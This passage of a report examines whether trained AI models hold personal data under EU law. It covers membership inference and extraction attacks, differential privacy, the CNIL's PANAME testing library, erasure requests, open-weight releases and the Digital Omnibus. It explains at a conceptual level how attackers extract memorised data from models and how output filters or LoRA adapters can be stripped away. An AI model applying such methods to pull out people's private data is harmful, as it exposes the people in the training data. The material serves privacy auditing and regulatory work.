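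Researchers often test on equal numbers of members and non-members, as in the first row. An attacker with a list of strangers is probably closer to the second row. But the first row applies to someone who already knows that a hospital trained its model on half of its patients, and that person can be almost certain about the 250 people flagged. This is one reason an attacker's additional information matters so much to the legal test.

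Those 250 people would not show up in the usual summary figure, average accuracy. The attack classifies only about 52% of the evenly split group correctly, and guessing would get 50%. In *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (2022), Carlini, Chien and colleagues argued that researchers should instead report how many members an attack identifies while keeping false alarms very rare, for example below 0.1%. Most earlier attacks did poorly by this measure. The paper's own attack compares the target model's response to a record with the responses of shadow models trained with and without that record. It was about ten times as powerful as earlier attacks at low false-alarm rates.

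Their measure suits the Board's test better than an average does. Hayes and colleagues obtained weak results on language models, but a score below 0.7 summarises performance across all thresholds, so it does not rule out a small group of people whom an attacker could identify reliably.

The rate of false alarms is itself hard to measure. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024) considers an outsider, such as an author suing over a language model, who wants to prove that the developer used a particular text. To be convincing, the author has to show that the attack would rarely flag the text if the developer had not used it. That would require knowing how the model would have behaved without the text, but the author does not know what else was in the training data and cannot afford to retrain the model. Comparing the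 text with newer writing doesn't solve this, because the attack may be detecting differences in subject or vocabulary between older and newer texts.

Zhang and colleagues accept two kinds of evidence. One is the extraction of long passages that the model is very unlikely to produce by chance. The other relies on a random string that the owner of a text inserts before publishing it, chosen from, say, 1,000 equally plausible strings. If the model later assigns that string a higher probability than any of the other 999, the chance of this happening by luck is one in 1,000.

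The objection is much weaker against a provider's tests of its own model. The provider knows what went into the training data and can set aside randomly chosen records before training, which gives it a fair group of non-members. If it waits until after training, suitable records may be hard to find. An authority that later checks the tests will depend on the provider's documentation of how it chose the groups.

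Failed attacks are harder to interpret. In *Auditing Privacy in Machine Learning* (2025), Bellet, a researcher at the French computing institute Inria, noted that membership inference requires an attacker to learn only one yes-or-no fact. A failed membership inference attack therefore rules out every other attack on the training data only if it was the best possible one. Bellet wrote that known attacks may be enough for a "best effort" assessment under the GDPR, but warned that stronger ones could exist.

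Differential privacy offers a guarantee that covers even attacks nobody has invented yet. Its strength depends on two numbers, *ε* and *δ*. For any membership inference attack, *t* ≤ e^*ε* × *f* + *δ*, where *t* is the share of members the attack catches and *f* is its false-alarm rate. If *ε* is 1 and *δ* is negligible, an attack with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% can catch at most about 0.27% of members. The attack in the table, which caught 5%, would be possible only if *ε* were at least 3.9. But the guarantee usually covers one record at a time, so it is weaker for a person who appears in many documents.

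An authority would also have to trust that the provider had applied the method correctly. Attacks on a model can disprove a claim of differential privacy but cannot confirm it. Bellet and his colleagues developed a cryptographic proof that lets an outsider verify the training without seeing the data or the model. It was practical for models of up to about 10,000 parameters, while language models have billions.

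### PANAME and the search for a common test

Vallet had spoken about the shortage of auditing tools on 27 September 2024, when Paris city councillors questioned him and three CNIL colleagues about AI. According to the Ville de Paris transcript, *Auditions d’acteurs du secteur de l’intelligence artificielle (IA)* (2024), he said that people use the word "audit" for many different things and that complex systems are difficult to inspect because they are opaque. He said the CNIL was only beginning to work on checking systems before their release. He mentioned joint work with a body that the transcript calls "APRN", probably a mishearing of PEReN, the French state's centre of expertise in digital regulation. He dismissed the idea of an all-purpose algorithmic toolbox but said the CNIL was already working on technical tools.

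At the hearing, Louis Dutheillet de La Mothe, the CNIL's secretary general, told the councillors that AI systems keep personal data in memory and can output them again. This was the remark most directly relevant to trained models, but he was describing a technical risk and did not say what legal status this gave a model.

Vallet also appeared in a 16-minute podcast episode by the privacy software company Transcend, dated 16 January 2025. The description of *Felicien Vallet, Head of AI at CNIL* lists risks to individuals, data minimisation, model training and the CNIL's plans, but does not include any view from him on whether a trained model contains personal data. Transcend (2025) gave all five episodes of the series the same date, so the conversation may predate the EDPB's Opinion.

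The CNIL and its partners announced their testing project, PANAME (Privacy Auditing of AI Models), on 26 June 2025. They planned to spend 18 months building a software library and to release all or part of it as open source. The CNIL's *PANAME* (2025) gives three reasons why companies made little use of existing attacks: the research was scattered, the code needed a lot of work before a company could use it in production, and there was no standard way to write the tests.

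PEReN is the main developer of the library. ANSSI, the national cybersecurity agency, contributes its knowledge of attacks on computer systems, and IPoP, a privacy research project, leads the scientific work. The CNIL steers the project and supplies the legal framework.

In early 2026 the partners invited public and private organisations in the EU to try the library, without payment. The CNIL described membership inference, attribute inference and model inversion as the main families of attack. Applicants had to say what data and models they would test and what access they could give. They could load a model directly, connect through an internal interface or supply predictions they had already calculated. The type of access affects what a test can show, since an attack using only a model's final answers reveals little about what someone with the parameters could do.

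The partners also asked whether applicants could provide shadow models and, if not, what prevented them. The need for shadow models is likely to be a serious limitation for large language models, because training even one comparable model can be very expensive. The PANAME library will run only some of the tests that a status analysis may require, so a good result would not by itself show that a model is anonymous.

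Testing can itself involve processing personal data, particularly if an attack succeeds. The CNIL considered that the trial could count as scientific research under the GDPR, but each participant remained the controller for its own tests. Participants had to identify a legal basis and set up safeguards such as a secure environment, and they could not use the results to make decisions about individuals.

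The trial was due to start with a workshop on 13 April 2026. A second round for the most active testers was possible, and a release was planned for the autumn. The CNIL's *Rapport annuel 2025* (2026), published in May, still described PANAME as a project to develop a library. There was no clear sign of a public release by early December 2026, so it is unclear whether the partners met their schedule. Developers can already use open-source tools such as Privacy Meter, which Bellet mentions, but they have to decide for themselves which attacks to run and how to present the results to an authority.

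## What follows for developers and for open-weight releases

If a model is not anonymous, its provider needs a legal basis for handling it. The provider must also inform the people whose data the model may contain, let them exercise their rights and keep the model secure. The CNIL applies these duties to everyone else who handles or uses the model, including distributors and deployers, but says that compliance depends heavily on the provider. The protection the model needs depends on what data someone could extract from it.

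### Legal basis and information

Developers who collect data from the web can seldom ask for consent, so private companies usually rely on legitimate interest. According to the CNIL's *AI system development* (2026), this requires a lawful and clearly defined interest, data that the developer needs, and no disproportionate effect on people's privacy. The EDPB says that developing a chatbot or a fraud detector, for example, may qualify as a legitimate interest. The EDPB's necessity test is harder to pass, because a developer who could achieve the same purpose with a model that involves no personal data does not need such data. A provider that keeps a non-anonymous model should therefore be ready to explain why an anonymous one would not have worked.

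Where people's interests seem to outweigh the developer's, extra safeguards can change the balance. The EDPB suggests offering an unconditional opt-out and leaving time between collecting the data and training on them, so that people can exercise their rights. Developers can also let people report that a model has reproduced their data and describe how to reproduce the problem. Such measures count as extra safeguards only if the GDPR does not already require them.

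The CNIL says the provider of a general-purpose model may state the model's purpose by naming the type of system, such as a large language model, and the functions it could technically perform. It considers "the development and improvement of an AI system" too vague. This is its reply to the common objection that nobody can state such a model's purpose before its abilities are known.

The provider must also tell people if a model may have memorised their data. When the data come from third parties and the provider cannot contact the people concerned, the CNIL may accept a general notice on the provider's website that lists the categories of sources or names a few of the main sources. This is practical, but few people will read the website of a company they have never dealt with, and those who do will not learn from the notice whether the company used their data.

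### Finding one person in a model

The CNIL states in *Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects’ rights* (2026) that people can exercise their rights over a non-anonymous model as well as over its training data. This is difficult in practice because training spreads each record's influence across many parameters. The CNIL accepts that providers generally cannot yet find everything a model has memorised about someone unless that person supplies more information. Under Article 11 of the GDPR, a provider may show that it cannot identify the person in its model, but it should then, where possible, say what further information would help.

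A person asking whether a language model contains their data could supply a prompt that they believe reveals it. The provider can also search the training data, if it still has them, and then test whether the model reproduces what it finds. The CNIL recommends that developers of generative models prepare a procedure for such requests, including a set of carefully chosen prompts.

A suspicious answer does not prove memorisation. The answer may be a guess based on general patterns, or the chatbot may have taken the information from a web search or a connected database. If it came from a database, the person may need to contact whoever added the database instead of the model's provider.

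If the provider confirms that the model memorised someone's data, it must tell that person and should include examples of the outputs if they ask for a copy. If the tests are inconclusive, the CNIL recommends telling the person that memorisation remains possible. That answer is honest but doesn't much help someone who wants to know what a chatbot might reveal about them.

### Retraining, filters and proportionality

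The CNIL considers retraining on changed data the most effective way to correct or erase data in a model. The provider may group several requests into one periodic retraining. The GDPR normally gives the provider one month to respond, with up to two more for complex or numerous requests. If it cannot retrain in time, it can use an output filter until the next version is ready. It must then give its users the new version and, if necessary, require them by contract to keep the model up to date.

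When retraining would be disproportionate, a filter may be enough for longer if the provider shows that it works and that people cannot get around it. This partly addresses CIPL's objection that retraining for each request could be excessive. The CNIL prefers filters that detect and mask personal data in general to a blacklist of people who have objected. With a blacklist, a chatbot's refusals to discuss certain people may reveal who objected and whose data the developer used.

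Two of the CNIL's examples show how it weighs requests. In one, a public figure asks for erasure from a large language model that was trained on many public sources and properly informs users about the functions of certain public figures. The provider may in principle refuse because retraining would be very expensive. In the other, a model for insurance companies reveals the financial settlement of a person's claim. The provider must in principle offer a solution, even though the person had not objected to the use of their data in training.

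The sensitivity of the data and the potential harm favour the person, while the cost and difficulty of a remedy favour the provider. False statements also count, such as a model wrongly presenting someone as a criminal or as dead. The weakness of this approach is that a provider can make erasure expensive by building a very large model without planning for requests. The CNIL partly addresses this by urging providers to make the training data or the model anonymous first, and by warning that requests they can refuse today may become feasible as research on unlearning improves.

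### When a leak appears later

A provider may conclude that its model is anonymous and later learn that someone has extracted personal data from it. The CNIL expects the provider to prevent further extraction and, where possible, find out whether anyone has exploited the weakness. The provider must also decide whether the leak is a data breach under Article 33 of the GDPR. If so, it must document the breach, notify the CNIL within 72 hours if people are likely to be at risk, and inform those people if the risk is high.

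A provider may escape liability for a breach if it carried out and documented a sufficient analysis, an unforeseeable advance later made the extraction possible, and it responded properly. Providers therefore have a strong reason to test thoroughly, because one that did not test for a well-known attack could hardly call it unforeseeable. In serious cases, the CNIL may still order the provider to retrain or withdraw the model.

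### What happens if the training was unlawful

The EDPB's Opinion also covers models that a developer trained without a valid legal basis. Supervisory authorities can fine the developer, temporarily restrict the processing, or order the developer to erase some of the training data. If partial erasure is impossible, they can order the developer to erase the whole dataset, the model or both, provided that is proportionate. They may consider the risk to people, the gravity of the infringement, the amount of data, and the cost and feasibility of the remedy, including retraining.

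Norda, an imaginary company, scraped posts from a health forum and trained a language model on them. It had no valid legal basis for this, and the model has memorised some of the posts.

**Norda runs the model itself** in its own chatbot. If an authority orders it to delete the unlawfully processed data, it cannot keep using those data in the chatbot. Without such an order, the authority must decide whether the unlawful training also makes the chatbot's processing unlawful. If Norda relies on legitimate interest, the unlawful training counts in the balancing test, partly because people who posted on the forum may not expect a chatbot to use their posts.

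Norda supplies the model to an insurer, which runs it on its own servers. Each company must show that its own processing is lawful. The insurer should check where the training data came from and whether an authority or court has found an infringement. The greater the risk to people in the training data, the more thorough its checks may need to be. For high-risk AI systems, the EU's AI Act requires the provider to declare that the system complies with data protection law, but this declaration is not conclusive. Authorities may count in the insurer's favour any filters and access limits that Norda built in and the insurer cannot bypass.

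If Norda anonymises the model before anyone deploys it, and can prove that the model is anonymous, the GDPR does not apply to running it. The unlawful training then does not affect later use of the model by Norda or the insurer. The GDPR still applies to personal data that users type into the chatbot, but the unlawful training does not make processing that data unlawful.

Anonymisation could therefore let Norda keep most of the commercial benefit of unlawful training. But the authority can still penalise the training, and the EDPB does not rule out an order to erase the model. It is unclear whether such an order would be proportionate once the model no longer threatens anyone's privacy. National law can also be stricter. The EDPB notes that Italy's data protection code prohibits using data that was processed in breach of data protection rules.

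### Why open weights are harder to control

In slides for the CNIL (2024), Vallet asked whether any constraints apply to distributing models trained on personal data. The CNIL has so far answered only in part. In its July 2024 draft guidance, it said that the potential benefits of open-source practices should count when assessing legitimate interest. The CNIL's *Respect and facilitate the exercise of data subjects’ rights* also allows an organisation that cannot identify recipients precisely, as with an open-source publication, to tell people only the categories of recipients.

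Criteo had asked the CNIL to adapt the duties on information and individual rights to open-source models, so as not to favour proprietary ones. Criteo (2024) also argued that publishing the training code or data should remain optional, because keeping them private helps providers stay competitive. The CNIL's flexibility about recipients meets part of the first request. But flexibility cannot remove the main difficulty, that a publisher loses control of the weights once other people have downloaded them.

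Several consequences follow from the CNIL's general rules, although it has not spelled them out for open weights:

- Anyone with the weights can attack them directly, with no limit on queries and no log for the publisher to inspect.
- The CNIL's route for taking the use of a system outside the GDPR requires that users cannot reach the model. A publisher of weights cannot meet this condition.
- A filter outside the weights does not satisfy a request for erasure, because users can remove it.
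- If the publisher retrains the model, people may keep using the old version. A licence can require them to update, but the publisher has little chance of enforcing this against unknown users.
- An order to withdraw the model can stop the publisher from distributing it, but cannot recall existing copies.

Developers therefore have to put most of the protection in place before release, by selecting data carefully, giving people time to object, and testing the model against attacks. They could also release the weights in stages, starting with researchers who agree to test them. None of this would make an open release unlawful in itself, but releasing weights openly does make mistakes harder to correct.

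A company that downloads the model and runs it for its own purposes is in much the same position as the insurer that used Norda's model, and should make similar checks. The GDPR generally doesn't apply to someone who runs the model for purely personal purposes, so it gives no remedy against that person even if the model reveals a stranger's address.

### Derivatives and Genmod

Copies are only part of the problem, because developers also build new models from published ones. The CNIL's *Un outil pour explorer la généalogie des modèles d’IA en source ouverte* describes four common methods. The effects on memorised data in the last column are inferences from how the methods work:

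| Derivative | How developers make it | Likely effect on memorised data |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned model | train the original further on specialised data | may weaken some memories, but can leave others and add new ones |
| Quantised model | round the parameters, for example from 32 to 16 bits | probably small with mild rounding |
| Adapter | adjust the original cheaply, usually with low-rank adaptation (LoRA) | the original parameters usually remain intact |
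| Merged model | combine layers from different models | depends on which layers the developer changes |

A derivative made with LoRA can keep everything the original model memorised, because LoRA leaves the original parameter matrix *W* unchanged. It adds the product of two much smaller matrices, *B* and *A*, so the model uses *W* + *BA*. If *W* is 4,096 by 4,096, it contains about 16.8 million numbers, while *B* and *A* at rank 8 contain 65,536 in total. Anyone who removes *BA* recovers the original model, so an adapter that stops a model from reciting someone's address does not erase the address.

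In the CNIL's example of a merge, a developer replaces one layer of model A with the average of that layer in models A and B. A's other layers are unchanged, so the new model may well retain much of what A memorised. Only tests on the new model could establish whether it does.

The CNIL's tool for tracing these relationships is Genmod, which Vallet's department developed with LINC and first released in November 2025. Users choose an open-weight model and see its ancestors (the models it was built from) and its descendants. According to the CNIL's *Open source AI project*, the aim is to help people find the models that might contain incorrect data about someone when a training dataset includes such data.

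Genmod uses public information about models and datasets on Hugging Face, a platform that hosted about two million models in September 2025. On 26 August 2026, the CNIL added an English version, faster searches and a process that allows weekly data updates. A search with no limit on the number of generations now takes about 20 seconds on average.

Genmod can show a person which models to investigate, but not whether those models still contain their data. It will also miss private copies, and it can trace a derivative only if public information links that derivative to its source. Even with a complete family tree, the person would have to make a separate request to each publisher. The CNIL presents the tool as an experiment and says it wants to study how people's rights could apply to open-source AI.

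More detailed guidance is overdue. In July 2025, the CNIL promised to issue recommendations in the second half of that year on non-anonymous models, open source and the responsibilities of different companies, followed by a public consultation. Digital Watch's *French data protection authority sets out 2026 GDPR and AI guidance agenda* lists clarification of non-anonymous models among the CNIL's plans for 2026. The CNIL's page on status analysis, dated 5 January 2026, describes the guidance as forthcoming, and there was no sign of it by early December 2026.

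### Whether the same weights can have a different status for different holders

The Court of Justice of the EU considered a related question in *EDPS v SRB* on 4 September 2025. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), an EU body that deals with failing banks, had collected comments from former shareholders and creditors of Banco Popular. It replaced their names with codes and sent some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte, which did not have the key to the codes. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees EU institutions, found that the SRB should have told these people about Deloitte. The General Court annulled the EDPS's decision, but the Court of Justice set that judgment aside (*Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P*, 2025).

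The Court held that a personal opinion necessarily relates to its author. It also held that coded data are not always personal data for the recipient, as Jones Day's *CJEU Clarifies Scope of Personal Data in EDPS v SRB Decision* (2025) explains. They are personal data if the recipient can reasonably identify the people concerned. The case arose under the data protection rules for EU institutions, but Baker Botts' *CJEU Clarifies Requirements and Definition of Pseudonymisation* points out that the GDPR defines personal data the same way.

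In principle, the same weights could be personal data for one holder and not for another. A cloud company that stores an encrypted model without the key has a good argument that it holds no personal data. A company that downloads ordinary open weights has a much weaker argument, because if the model has memorised a name and address, the company may need only a prompt to extract them. Deloitte, by contrast, lacked the key that linked comments to people.

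The publisher is in an even weaker position. In a 2023 case on vehicle identification numbers, *Gesamtverband Autoteile-Handel*, the Court held that information can be personal data for the organisation that makes it available if the recipients have reasonable means of identifying people. The Court returned to this reasoning in *EDPS v SRB*. If a developer offers weights to everyone, some recipients will probably know how to attack the model.

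The judgment also covers the duty to tell people who will receive their data. Clifford Chance's *Pseudonymized data after EDPS v SRB* (2025) notes that this duty depends on the controller's position when it collects the data. By analogy, a developer that plans to pass on a model containing personal data may need to tell people so at collection, even if some recipients could not identify anyone.

### The Digital Omnibus

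In November 2025, two months after the judgment, the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law. It would have added a relative test to the GDPR's definition of personal data. Information would not be personal for an organisation that had no reasonable means of identifying the person, even if another organisation did. It also would not become personal for the first organisation merely because a later recipient could identify someone.

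For AI models, this would mainly have helped companies that host or pass on weights without being able to extract data from them. It would have helped the original developer less, because the developer often has the training data and can check whether an output matches a real record. The EDPB and the EDPS opposed the change. According to IAPP's *EU member states leaked Digital Omnibus compromise proposal eliminates revised GDPR definition*, they argued that a definition should state what personal data is, rather than what it is not.

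The Council of the EU, which represents the member states, rejected the new definition. In one working paper, it instead proposed an Article 29a, which would move part of the test in Recital 26 into the binding text and ask the EDPB for an opinion on pseudonymisation and anonymisation. A Council compromise text (2026) added a paragraph about passing on data or making them available, which could matter for published weights.

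The Council of the EU announced its negotiating position on 21 October 2026 in *Digital rulebook* (2026). White reported the next day in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that the position keeps the existing definition of personal data and adds wording on pseudonymisation. It also clarifies the legal basis for using personal data to train AI.

Negotiations between the institutions on the Digital Omnibus could not begin until the European Parliament had agreed its position. In October, the privacy group noyb counted more than 1,000 proposed amendments on the GDPR and online privacy (*Ranking*, 2026). The European Parliamentary Research Service's *Plenary round-up* (2026) lists votes on two other omnibus packages in late November, but not on this one. The Digital Omnibus was therefore still a proposal in early December 2026, and the GDPR's existing definition of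 personal data still applied.
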